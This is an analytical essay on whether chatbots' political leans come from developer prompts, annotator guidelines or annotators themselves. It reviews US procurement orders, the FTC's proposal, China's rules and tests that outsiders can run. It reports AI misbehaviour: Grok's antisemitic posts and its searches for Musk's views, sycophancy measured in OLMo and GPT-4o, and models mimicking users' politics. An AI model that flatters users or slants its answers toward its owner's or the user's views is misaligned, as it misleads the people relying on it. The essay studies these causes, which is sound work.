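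Annotator guidelines are also relevant to the guideline effect, and they show how much room annotators had to apply their own views. OpenAI's 2022 extract, now more than four years old, is the fullest set of political guidelines for annotators that a company has released voluntarily. Most of what is known about other companies' internal rules comes from leaks. In August 2025 Reuters obtained more than 200 pages of Meta's standards for what staff and contractors should accept from its chatbots. One rule allowed a chatbot to write a paragraph arguing that Black people are less intelligent than white people. An outsider who saw such a paragraph without the standards might have blamed the training text or a careless annotator.

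Outsiders would need to know who the annotators are to judge their effect on a chatbot's opinions, but companies disclose less about this than about anything else. OpenAI's InstructGPT paper reported a survey that 19 of about 40 contractors answered. The survey covered age, sex, ethnicity, nationality and education, but not politics or religion, which would matter more for opinions on abortion. None of the six companies is known to publish such figures for the annotators behind its current chatbot.

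Anthropic dates its prompts, OpenAI dates the editions of its Model Spec, and GitHub keeps a history of xAI's uploads, so outsiders can check whether a shift in a chatbot's answers followed an edit. But these records don't cover changes to annotator guidelines, and a company can retrain a model without changing any of these documents.

Meta and DeepSeek have also released the weights of some of their models, and Google has released the weights of Gemma, so outsiders can test these models without any system-level instructions.

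### The US order on "woke AI"

On 23 July 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, which restricts the language models that federal agencies may buy. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), sets out two "Unbiased AI Principles". "Truth-seeking" requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully, put accuracy and objectivity first, and indicate uncertainty when the evidence is incomplete or conflicting. "Ideological neutrality" requires the model to be a nonpartisan tool that does not manipulate answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion).

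Under the second principle, developers may not "intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" in a model's outputs unless the user prompts those judgments or can readily see them. A vendor that secretly added "argue against abortion" to a system prompt would break this rule, but the same line would probably be allowed if users could read it. If annotators gave the model an ideological lean without anyone intending it, that would not be an intentionally encoded judgment, although an agency could still object that the model isn't neutral.

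Trump also told the budget office to let vendors meet the transparency requirement by disclosing a model's system prompt, specifications, evaluations or other documents, and to avoid demanding weights where practicable. He didn't say whether showing a prompt to a purchasing officer makes it "readily accessible to the end user", who may be an employee who never sees the vendor's documents.

One of Trump's examples was a model, evidently Gemini, that had changed the race or sex of popes, Founding Fathers and Vikings. He blamed its training, but the available accounts point mainly to software that rewrote users' requests. An agency that inspected only the training of such a product could miss the cause.

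In the order, Trump also took positions on what counts as ideology, listing unconscious bias, intersectionality and systemic racism among the concepts that amount to DEI when a model incorporates them. A chatbot could therefore fail the neutrality test for naming unconscious bias as one possible cause of a pay gap. OpenAI faced the same difficulty when it had to tell annotators which topics were controversial, but its list didn't determine which companies could sell to the government.

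### How agencies apply the order

Russell Vought, the director of the Office of Management and Budget, issued the guidance on 11 December 2025. Vought (2025), in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, repeated the neutrality principle but left out the words "such as DEI". He told agencies to ask every vendor of a language model for at least four things:

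- an acceptable use policy
- a model, system or data card, which summarizes matters such as training, risks and test scores
- guides for users
- a way for users to report outputs that violate the principles

System prompts are not on this list, but an agency may ask for them at a second, "enhanced" level if its planned use of the model calls for more information. At that level it can also request the results of political bias tests, a description of the filters, and any changes the vendor made to comply with rules from a government other than the US federal government. That would cover Chinese content rules and, as written, the laws of American states.

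Vought's guidance doesn't mention annotator guidelines or annotators' demographics. An agency might obtain the guidelines if it thought to ask about training that affects factual accuracy. The guidance is therefore more useful for judging the instruction effect than for judging the other two. It also does little for the public, because vendors give these documents to agencies and nobody has to publish them. Hickok (2026) criticizes the guidance for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for weak scrutiny of existing contracts.

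Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing rules, and the guidance expires in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it. The Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026) applies the guidance to that department. Under the department's contract clause, an AI system must not systematically favour or disfavour any party, ideology or viewpoint by default. Contractors must test for bias, with paired prompts where feasible, and describe their system prompts if the government asks. The department can withhold payment from a contractor who doesn't fix a violation.

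This clause goes further than Trump's ban on intentional encoding, because the contractor would have to correct a model even if annotators had made it lean left by accident. It is also hard to reconcile with truth-seeking. A chatbot that states the scientific consensus on climate change puts the sceptics' viewpoint at a disadvantage, but one that avoids stating it is less accurate.

The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the federal government, revised its proposed AI clause in 2026. Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data Safeguarding Requirements* compares the two drafts. In March the agency named DEI as a prohibited dogma. In June it removed that mention but listed ways a vendor might introduce a slant, including the choice of training data, fine-tuning, retrieved references and system prompts. The list matches the influences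 on a chatbot's answers fairly well, but an agency would probably struggle to check most of them.

The final clause became mandatory for new contracts on 19 October 2026. Will (2026) reports in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* that the GSA removed the ban on embedding partisan judgments and nearly all mention of the Unbiased AI Principles. Contractors must now use "reasonable efforts" to make a model accurate and objective, and must report within seven days any change that materially increases bias. The government may still run automated tests for "unsolicited ideological content" and suspend a model at any time.

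Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, responded to the removal with "Hallelujah". She said the changes reflect how unworkable the requirement was, technically and contractually (Will, 2026, *‘Hallelujah’*).

Trump's order remains in force, however, and other agencies are still building on it. In a memo quoted in R Street Institute's *Tech leader*, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth rejected models with ideological "tuning" and ordered that benchmarks for objectivity be a main criterion for purchases. On 20 October, a day after the GSA's clause became mandatory, the Pentagon's head of contracting policy sent templates for enforcing the two principles. He told staff that compliance was mandatory, according to *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026). A company selling the same chatbot to several agencies can therefore face different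 definitions of neutrality.

### Treating a slanted answer as consumer fraud

Federal purchasing rules don't cover the chatbots most people use, but consumer protection law might. On 9 July 2025, according to Kelley Drye's *State AGs, and Mark Twain, Hold Companies Accountable for AI Use*, Missouri's attorney general, Andrew Bailey, sent demand letters to Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta. Their chatbots had responded to the request "Rank the last five presidents from best to worst, specifically regarding antisemitism."

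The Missouri Attorney General's *Attorney General Bailey Fights To Expose Big Tech Censorship Of President Trump* argues that companies might be deceiving Missouri's consumers by advertising their chatbots as neutral. ChatGPT, Meta AI and Gemini ranked Trump last, even though he had moved the US embassy in Israel to Jerusalem and signed the Abraham Accords, agreements between Israel and several Arab states. Bailey considered these answers contrary to objective fact. He also accused Microsoft's Copilot of giving a misleading answer, but didn't say that it had ranked Trump last.

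The theory fails because it treats a ranking as a fact. The embassy move is a fact, but how much it should count in a ranking of presidents on antisemitism is a judgement, which is what the user had asked for. The ranking also doesn't prove that a company intended it. Bailey did ask for useful evidence, though. His requests included whether the companies had coached their algorithms to treat political viewpoints differently, and all internal records on how they select or censor inputs. Those records might have shown whether anyone gave annotators or models a rule about Trump.

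In Platformer's *The campaign to make it illegal for ChatGPT to criticize Trump*, two law professors said the companies had a strong legal position. Genevieve Lakier of the University of Chicago cited the Supreme Court's unanimous 2024 ruling in *NRA v. Vullo*, which concerned a New York regulator who had pressed insurers to stop doing business with the NRA. She said an official who can enforce consumer law still can't use the threat of enforcement to change how a private product ranks a president. Evelyn Douek of Stanford thought the letters could work anyway, because companies often prefer to appease politicians. Platformer also noted that Bailey had not sent a letter to xAI, whose chatbot had just called itself MechaHitler.

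Bailey left office that September, and his letters are not known to have led to a lawsuit or a public finding. It is also unknown whether any of the four companies changed a chatbot because of them.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) revived a version of the theory on 1 July 2026, when it proposed a policy statement on AI accuracy. The FTC argues that users expect accurate answers, so a company that steers a chatbot towards undisclosed ideological objectives may be deceiving them. Unlike Bailey, it focuses on hidden steering rather than one unwelcome answer. Its example, quoted in Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *CTRL + ALT + DECEIVE* (2026), is a developer that secretly trains a model to distort factual answers to correct "historical injustices in the facts". The law firm points out that only one of the FTC's examples is a real case, and that it concerned exaggerated claims about what a product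 could do.

According to Rozen and Godoy (2026), in *US FTC says AI bias safeguards may run afoul of consumer law*, the proposal could also put a company at risk if it trains a chatbot to avoid answers that discriminate against particular groups. The FTC's *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) adds that complying with a state law would be no excuse, and gives the example of Colorado's AI act, which the state passed to curb discrimination by automated systems. A developer could thus have to choose between meeting state and federal requirements for the same training rule.

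Companies can comply through disclosure, but the FTC's proposed policy would require more of it than Trump's order does. Reed Smith's *FTC proposes policy prohibiting deceptive steering of AI products and services* (2026) explains that a company would have to tell consumers repeatedly, clearly and conspicuously that its system puts other objectives first. Publishing a specification on a website that few users visit might not be enough.

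Critics object that the FTC would be policing opinions. *The FTC's National Nanny Returns* (Fentonmiller, 2026) notes that the proposal identifies no deceived consumers, and argues that the proposal ignores Supreme Court rulings protecting new media such as video games. *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal* (Noble and Tsukayama, 2026) argues that the government may not decide what is true. Public comments closed on 31 July, and the FTC is not known to have adopted the statement.

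### China's rules for developers

In China, the government dictates part of what a developer's guidelines must contain. The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, require companies that offer chatbots to the Chinese public to uphold "core socialist values". The measures prohibit content that incites people to subvert state power, harms the country's image or undermines national unity.

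The Measures cover how chatbots are trained. Developers must write clear annotation rules that meet the official requirements, train their annotators and check samples of their work. If a chatbot produces illegal content, the company must stop it and correct the problem, for example by training the model further. Officials can require a company to explain its training data and annotation rules. Vought's list for American agencies doesn't mention annotation rules by name.

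In 2024, China's cybersecurity standards committee issued a technical document that set numerical thresholds for these duties. Under this document, a developer prepares at least 500 questions that its model should refuse and at least 500 that it should not. Testers draw at least 300 questions from each set, and the model must refuse at least 95 percent of the first sample and at most 5 percent of the second. A national standard with the same purpose took effect in November 2025.

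The second set has to include questions about China's political system, history and national heroes. To pass, a developer has to train its chatbot to answer some of these questions rather than refuse everything about Chinese politics, and other rules limit what the answers may contain. Developers also need a list of at least 10,000 forbidden keywords, which would help explain why DeepSeek's servers block some requests before the model can reply.

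This makes the developer's own intentions less informative about the three effects. If DeepSeek's model refuses to discuss Tiananmen Square, the company may have written the guideline, but it had little choice. Chinese annotators who wanted an open answer would have had little freedom to reward one.

### Governments as a source of a chatbot's views

American officials don't prescribe doctrine in this way, and a company can decline to sell to the government. There is also a reasonable case for the government testing the chatbots it buys. Civil servants serve people of every party, so they need a chatbot that doesn't favour one. Official tests would also be a check on companies that otherwise evaluate their own chatbots.

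But vague definitions of neutrality give officials more power. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation told Will that "unsolicited ideological content" could mean very different things to different people. She worried that officials could use the phrase as a pretext for refusing to work with a company over content they dislike. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thought the GSA's final clause still left officials some room to coerce vendors, though less than the drafts had.

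The June draft would have let the GSA test models without disclosing its benchmarks in advance. A vendor that doesn't know how officials will test its model has a reason to be cautious about anything they might call ideological. Secrecy makes a test harder to game, but it also stops outsiders from checking whether the test is biased.

Whether such pressure affects the public depends on how a company responds. It could write a separate system prompt for federal customers and leave everyone else's answers unchanged. If it changed its annotator guidelines or retrained the model instead, the government's idea of neutrality would influence what ordinary users read about abortion. Something similar appears to have happened with DeepSeek. China's Measures apply only to services offered to the public in mainland China, but DeepSeek's model still censored some answers on Microsoft's servers.

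## How to tell a developer's intervention from an annotator effect

People often attribute a chatbot's left-of-centre opinions to the young, educated, liberal annotators who helped train it. Some evidence supports this, but most of that evidence would look the same if the developer's guidelines or the pre-training text had caused the lean.

### Whose opinions tuned models match

Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, put 1,498 multiple-choice questions from Pew Research surveys to nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs. They compared the models' answers with those of 60 groups of Americans. For a question with N ordered options, a model's match with a group was

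1 − d / (N − 1),

where d is the average number of steps along the scale by which the model's answers would have to shift to match the group's. If everyone in a group answers "a great deal" and the model always picks the next of four options, "a fair amount", the score is 1 − 1/3, or 0.67. A perfect match scores 1.

The base models' opinions were closest to those of Americans with lower incomes, moderate politics and a Protestant or Catholic faith, while OpenAI's models tuned on human feedback were closest to liberal, well-educated and well-paid people. The latter profile resembles what Ouyang and colleagues reported about InstructGPT's annotators. Of the annotators who answered OpenAI's survey, about three-quarters were under 35, about nine in ten had a degree, and none were 65 or older. People over 65 were also among the groups the models matched poorly.

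### Why a demographic match isn't proof

Santurkar and colleagues note the resemblance but decline to infer from it who the annotators were, because OpenAI has not disclosed the data or annotators behind its commercial models. The InstructGPT survey also gives the explanation only limited support. Only 17 percent of respondents were American, while 22 percent were Filipino and 22 percent Bangladeshi, and OpenAI didn't ask about politics. Young graduates in Manila may not share American liberals' views on abortion or guns.

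Similarly, the poor match with older people may not result from the lack of older annotators, because the base models also matched people over 65 poorly, and no annotator had rated those models' answers.

Tuning made OpenAI's model match both liberals and conservatives less well, with a larger drop for conservatives. The base model davinci scored 0.774 for liberals and 0.773 for conservatives, while the tuned text-davinci-003 scored 0.721 and 0.683. One reason both scores fell is that text-davinci-003 typically put more than 99 percent of its probability on a single answer, and real groups are rarely that unanimous. Liberal annotators could produce this pattern if training amplified their preferences, but so could a guideline or a slanted set of example answers.

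AI21's tuned model, by contrast, stayed close to the base models, although AI21 had also used human feedback. *The Ghost Annotator* (2026), a study of content moderation, reports that models from Meta and Alibaba show the same mismatch with demographic groups. It suggests that the cause is the annotation tasks or, more broadly, the pre-training text.

Inferring the politics of a model's training data from the model's own politics is also risky. In *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, Terry (2026) trained one version of a model to prefer coastal sports teams and another to prefer Southern ones, expecting the first to become more liberal and the second more conservative. Both versions gave political answers quite unlike the original model's, but usually similar to each other and with no clear partisan lean.

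InstructGPT's annotators disagreed with one another on about 27 percent of comparisons, and Ouyang and colleagues also describe other influences on the model. OpenAI's customers supplied most of the prompts for the rankings, and OpenAI had chosen those customers from a waiting list that started with its own employees. Only 7.7 percent of the prompts used to train the reward model asked for opinionated content, and 1.1 percent asked for a moral judgement, so the annotators had few chances to reward a political stance directly.

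The rating form may also have influenced annotators. They had to mark whether each answer expressed an opinion or a moral judgement, on a list mostly of faults such as harmful advice and violent content. Whatever their politics, annotators could reasonably conclude that expressing an opinion was a fault too.

### Experiments that change the annotators

The direct way to measure an annotator effect is to keep the guidelines fixed, change the annotators and train again. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) came close to this in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*. They had 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rate a chatbot's answers on gender-related subjects, and gave everyone the same definitions of qualities such as toxicity and emotional awareness. They trained separate copies of seven models on ratings from liberals or conservatives,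 women or men, and white or Black participants.

The models trained on liberals' ratings scored about 5 percentage points higher on emotional awareness than those trained on conservatives' ratings. The models trained on women's ratings gave answers about 3.5 points less toxic than those trained on men's. These effects are small, perhaps partly because members of the same group often disagreed. Agreement within groups on toxicity was between 0.33 and 0.44, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance.

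Some of the researchers' own choices mattered more. Training on every rating reduced toxicity by 24 points, compared with 16 when they kept only majority verdicts and 4 when they kept only unanimous ones. Part of this difference may come from the amount of data, since people disagreed about most answers and requiring unanimity discards those answers.

The experiment shows that annotators can change a model's behaviour even when the definitions are held fixed. It doesn't show how large the effect would be for political opinions, because Ali and colleagues measured tone and offensiveness, not whether a model took a side on an issue such as abortion. Liberals and conservatives could well differ more about abortion than about whether an answer is emotionally aware.

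The same ratings can also produce different values in different models. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, examined reward models that one developer had built on Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama using the same preference data. For the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", the Gemma version gave its highest scores to variations of "Love" and the Llama version to variations of "Freedom". Christian and colleagues traced the difference to the pre-trained models, and it persisted when they trained their own reward models under identical conditions. The annotators and their guidelines were the same for both versions, so neither could explain the difference.

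### A worked example

Suppose a developer asks annotators to choose between two answers about abortion, one that takes a side and one that doesn't. It tests each of two pools of annotators, first without a rule about taking sides and then with the rule "take no side". The invented figures below show the share of annotators who prefer the answer that takes a side.

| | No rule | "Take no side" | Drop |
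|---|---|---|---|
| Pool 1 | 70% | 15% | 55 points |
| Pool 2 | 40% | 10% | 30 points |
| Gap between pools | 30 points | 5 points | 25 points |

The guideline effect is the drop caused by the rule, averaged over the two pools:

[(70 − 15) + (40 − 10)] / 2 = (55 + 30) / 2 = 42.5 points.

The annotator effect is the gap between the pools, averaged over the two guidelines:

[(70 − 40) + (15 − 10)] / 2 = (30 + 5) / 2 = 17.5 points.

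The interaction is the amount by which the rule changes the gap:

(70 − 40) − (15 − 10) = 30 − 5 = 25 points.

The gap shrinks because a firm rule leaves fewer judgements to the annotators' own views, even if nobody's opinion about abortion changes. If annotators in both pools follow the rule 77 percent of the time and otherwise choose as they would have without it, pool 1 prefers the partisan answer in 0.23 × 70 = 16 percent of cases and pool 2 in 0.23 × 40 = 9 percent. Both figures are close to those in the table.

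After training, the difference between the two situations could be larger still. Without the rule, the reward-model formula given earlier scores the answer that takes a side 0.85 higher than its rival with pool 1 and 0.41 lower with pool 2, so training would push the two chatbots in opposite directions. With the rule, that answer scores 1.73 lower with pool 1 and 2.20 lower with pool 2, so both chatbots would learn to avoid taking a side. A tester who saw only the two chatbots trained with the rule might conclude that annotators never matter, even though they would matter without it.

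When a developer changes both the annotators and the rule at once, it is also hard to tell how much each change contributed. Replacing pool 1 with pool 2 and adding the rule lowers the share from 70 to 10 percent, a drop of 60 points. If the rule is counted first, it accounts for 55 of those points and the new annotators for 5. If the new annotators are counted first, each change accounts for 30. Averaging the two orders gives 42.5 points for the rule and 17.5 for the annotators, but nobody could learn these figures by observing the finished chatbot.

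### Ruling out the user's wording

A tester should check whether the question itself produced the answer before looking for a cause inside the company. In *Framing the Narrative*, Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) tested ten models on political topics in the United States, Britain and Australia. They call a model's tendency to shift towards the political position conveyed by a user's message "ideological mimicry".

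One treatment swapped only a question's loaded terms, such as "undocumented migrants" and "illegal immigrants", and kept its substance. On a five-point scale, the answers moved by an average of 0.74 points towards the side that uses the term. The average shift was 0.28 points for immigration and 1.10 for the war in Gaza. Changing the terms reversed which side the model supported in 16.9 percent of pairs for the seven open-weight models, compared with 4.2 percent for the three closed models. Building a political assumption into the question had a larger effect, 1.14 points on average, though part of that may be the model responding to the assumption itself.

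The researchers also told the models whether the user was liberal or conservative, and the answers to identical questions differed between the two by 0.61 points (Claude Haiku 5.5) to 1.48 points (Alibaba's Qwen 3.6). Telling the models the user's race, gender, age or education made little difference.

Two people who post contradictory screenshots of the same chatbot may both be honest, and the developer may have changed nothing between the two conversations. A tester should repeat identical wording in a fresh conversation, with any stored memory of the user turned off. Averaging the answers to two opposed wordings would still give a result about a quarter of a point away from the answers to ordinary survey questions, because wordings from the side that liberal users also favoured moved answers by 0.74 points, while opposing ones moved them by only 0.23 in the other direction.

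Mimicry can come from training, and Macmillan-Scott and colleagues don't claim to know which stage produces it. But a difference in answers is evidence of a change over time only if the tester has kept the user constant.

### Tests that outsiders can run

#### An abrupt change without a new model

Annotators can't change a finished chatbot overnight, because someone has to collect their ratings, train on them and release new weights. If answers change within hours and the model stays the same, the likely causes are an edited instruction, a new filter or different search results.

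It is hard to know whether the model has stayed the same. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that OpenAI's June 2023 update to GPT-3.5 cut the share of answers that judges considered conservative to 1.9 percent, although the model kept its name. The flattery that GPT-4o's users noticed in April 2025 also appeared suddenly, and OpenAI blamed it mainly on training. If a company offers dated versions through its API, a tester can avoid this problem by using the same version throughout.

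#### The app against the API

If a chatbot refuses a question in the consumer app but the same model answers it through the API, something outside the model probably caused the refusal. It could be the system prompt, a filter, a search or the app's memory of the user, and this comparison alone can't show which.

Testing a model through its API doesn't always show how it behaves without the developer's intervention. Requests to Grok's API carried about 900 words that the Convovo testers had not written and could not read. The app and the API can also give the same answers because the developer has trained the same policy into the model's weights, as Anthropic does with political neutrality.

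#### Swapped prompts

The most direct way to measure the effect of a developer's instructions is to run the same model with and without the actual prompt, if the tester has it. Suppose a chatbot refuses 60 percent of questions about abortion with the prompt and 20 percent without it. The prompt then accounts for 40 percentage points, and the other 20 come from the weights or anything else left in place.

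It works only with the prompt the developer actually used, and leaked or published prompts are often incomplete. An invented prompt shows only what an instruction could do. The 40 points also depend on how readily the model follows instructions as a result of its training.

#### Search switched off

Turning off search shows whether a chatbot's lean depends on the pages it reads. If the lean remains, it probably comes from the weights or the instructions. In the Convovo test, GPT still favored Democrats without search, while Grok mostly stopped recommending anyone.

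This test can mislead. Grok, for example, may just have had too little information about the candidates. Giving both chatbots the same pages would be a better test.

#### The base model against the tuned one

For open models, a tester can check whether a political lean existed before post-training. Ceron and colleagues found that it did in most of the models they studied, though post-training may still have strengthened it. The preference data for OLMo 3, one of the models studied, contained about 4.5 left-leaning documents for every right-leaning one, a greater imbalance than in its pre-training text.

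The comparison is more informative when the developer has released the model from each training stage in between. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, used such releases to study sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter users and agree with them. Timoneda gives the usual explanation, that annotators prefer agreeable answers and the model learns to supply them. Yang and colleagues tested three open models on three benchmarks and found that preference training raised sycophancy in only four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average. On questions about philosophy, politics and language research, OLMo 3 agreed with the user 72 percent of the time as a base model, 80 percent after training on example answers and 82 percent after preference training. The rate then rose to 94 percent after a further stage that rewarded answers a computer could check.

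Yang and colleagues conclude that developers' choices of data may be more responsible than human preferences. This seems right for the models they tested, but we can't always tell who caused a behaviour from the training stage at which it appears. InstructGPT's annotators wrote example answers as well as ranking the model's answers, so an effect that appears when a model is trained on examples can still be an annotator effect. Base models are also difficult to question, and the companies behind the most popular chatbots rarely release them.

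#### Documents

A guideline, specification or prompt can show that a developer wanted a behaviour, and its date can show whether the instruction came before the behaviour. The document also indicates how much discretion annotators had. OpenAI said in 2023 that it outlined a few categories for annotators because it couldn't foresee every question. On subjects outside those categories, annotators probably relied more on their own judgement.

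Even a genuine document can mislead readers who mistake its purpose. The longest excerpt of annotator instructions in the InstructGPT paper comes from the final evaluation, for which OpenAI told annotators to value truth and harmlessness above helpfulness in most cases. When annotators produced the training data, OpenAI had told them to put helpfulness first. A reader who took the excerpt for the training guidelines would get the priorities backwards.

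None of these six tests separates a guideline effect from an annotator effect, because both change the model's weights. An outsider can at most show that a lean came from post-training and then look for a written rule. If a firm rule predicts the behaviour, the guideline is the better explanation. If the rule is vague or the behaviour contradicts it, annotators, example answers and training mistakes become more likely causes.

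### Applying the tests to Gemini and Grok

#### Gemini's images

The evidence for a developer intervention is strongest for Gemini's image generator, because Google admitted tuning it to show a range of people. Users who asked for a German soldier in 1943 got pictures of Black soldiers without asking for them, so their wording can't explain the pictures. The cause of the refusals to draw white people is still unclear. It could have been a safety filter, a guideline or the annotators.

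#### Gemini's text answers

The abrupt-change test gives only weak evidence here. Gemini's answer about Stalin changed within about a week, but a single reply can differ by chance, and Google may have updated the model.

The cause of the general lean that Sergey Brin acknowledged in Gemini is undecided. Google has not published Gemini's annotator guidelines or base model, so outsiders can't run the two most useful tests. Google has published the weights of its Gemma models, but these are different models. A lean in Gemma's base version would make it more likely, but not certain, that Gemini's lean came from pre-training.

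#### Grok in July 2025

Several tests suggest that xAI's instructions changed Grok's political answers. In the New York Times test, the answers moved back and forth as xAI edited the prompt, and a version without the public instructions was much more neutral. The questions stayed the same, so the user's wording can't explain the changes. Although the model also switched from Grok 3 to Grok 4, the instructions are by far the best explanation.

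The antisemitic posts are harder to explain fully. Their sudden start and end point to the instructions, as xAI said, but one of the instructions it blamed was to reflect the tone and context of a post. Grok was therefore partly mimicking the posts it replied to, and the same prompt might have produced nothing offensive in a polite thread. xAI had also told annotators to look for "woke ideology", and their ratings may have made Grok more likely to act on an instruction about offending people. Only xAI could test this, by running the same prompt on a version of Grok trained with different guidelines or annotators.

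#### Grok 4's searches for Musk's views

When Willison changed "you" to "one" in the question, Grok instead set out the arguments for each side. Grok had no known instruction to run the searches, so the behavior probably came from its weights.

We don't know why Grok looks up Musk's position. It may have learned from pre-training text that a company's product represents its owner, or annotators may have rewarded answers that matched xAI's positions, with or without a guideline to do so. Turning off search would show whether Grok also knew Musk's position without looking it up, but would not distinguish between these explanations.

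### Developers also choose their annotators

One objection is that annotator effects are also developer interventions, because the developer recruits and screens the annotators and can dismiss them. A company that hires people who already agree with it can get the answers it wants without writing a rule.

The way OpenAI's researchers chose annotators for InstructGPT could have affected the annotators' political mix. The researchers labelled a set of sensitive material, some of it political, and compared applicants' labels with their own. They did the same with rankings of answers, and aimed to keep people who agreed with them at least 75 percent of the time. They also graded applicants' own answers to sensitive prompts. Suppose liberal applicants agree with the researchers on 80 percent of the items in such a test and conservative applicants on 70 percent. If the test is long enough, a strict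 cut-off at 75 percent admits nearly all the liberals and hardly any of the conservatives. The researchers may have wanted only careful workers, and they noted that they could not legally hire by demographic group.

Ouyang and colleagues found some evidence that screening annotators mattered little overall. They hired a second group from the same suppliers without the screening test, and those annotators preferred InstructGPT to the older GPT-3 about as often as the screened ones did. They also divided the screened annotators into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. The reward models predicted the choices of people in the remaining group 69.6 percent of the time, compared with 72.4 percent for the people whose rankings they had learned from. But few of the prompts asked for opinions, and people of any political view could prefer InstructGPT to a model that often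 failed to answer the question.

The objection is right that a developer that screens annotators for agreement is still responsible for a lean they cause. The developer can also affect the result after hiring, by how it combines the annotators' judgments. If the developer in the worked example has many annotators judge each prompt and keeps only the majority verdict, pool 1's 70 percent becomes 100 percent and pool 2's 40 percent becomes zero. The gap between the pools grows from 30 points to 100, although neither the annotators nor their guidelines have changed.

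But who is responsible for a lean is a separate question from what caused it. The annotator effect is the same size whether the company chose its annotators deliberately, carelessly or at random. Telling an annotator effect from a developer's intervention also matters for anyone trying to correct a lean. Replacing pool 1 with pool 2 would change the share by 30 points without the "take no side" rule but by only 5 with it, so a company that kept the rule and responded to complaints by hiring a more balanced workforce would achieve very little.

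The definition of a developer intervention used here covers only written instructions, so it excludes selecting annotators for their politics. A developer could still steer a chatbot this way, and it would be harder to detect because it leaves no trace in a prompt or guideline. A company could measure the effect of its screening by having screened and unscreened annotators rank the same political answers under the same guidelines, then comparing models trained on each set of rankings.
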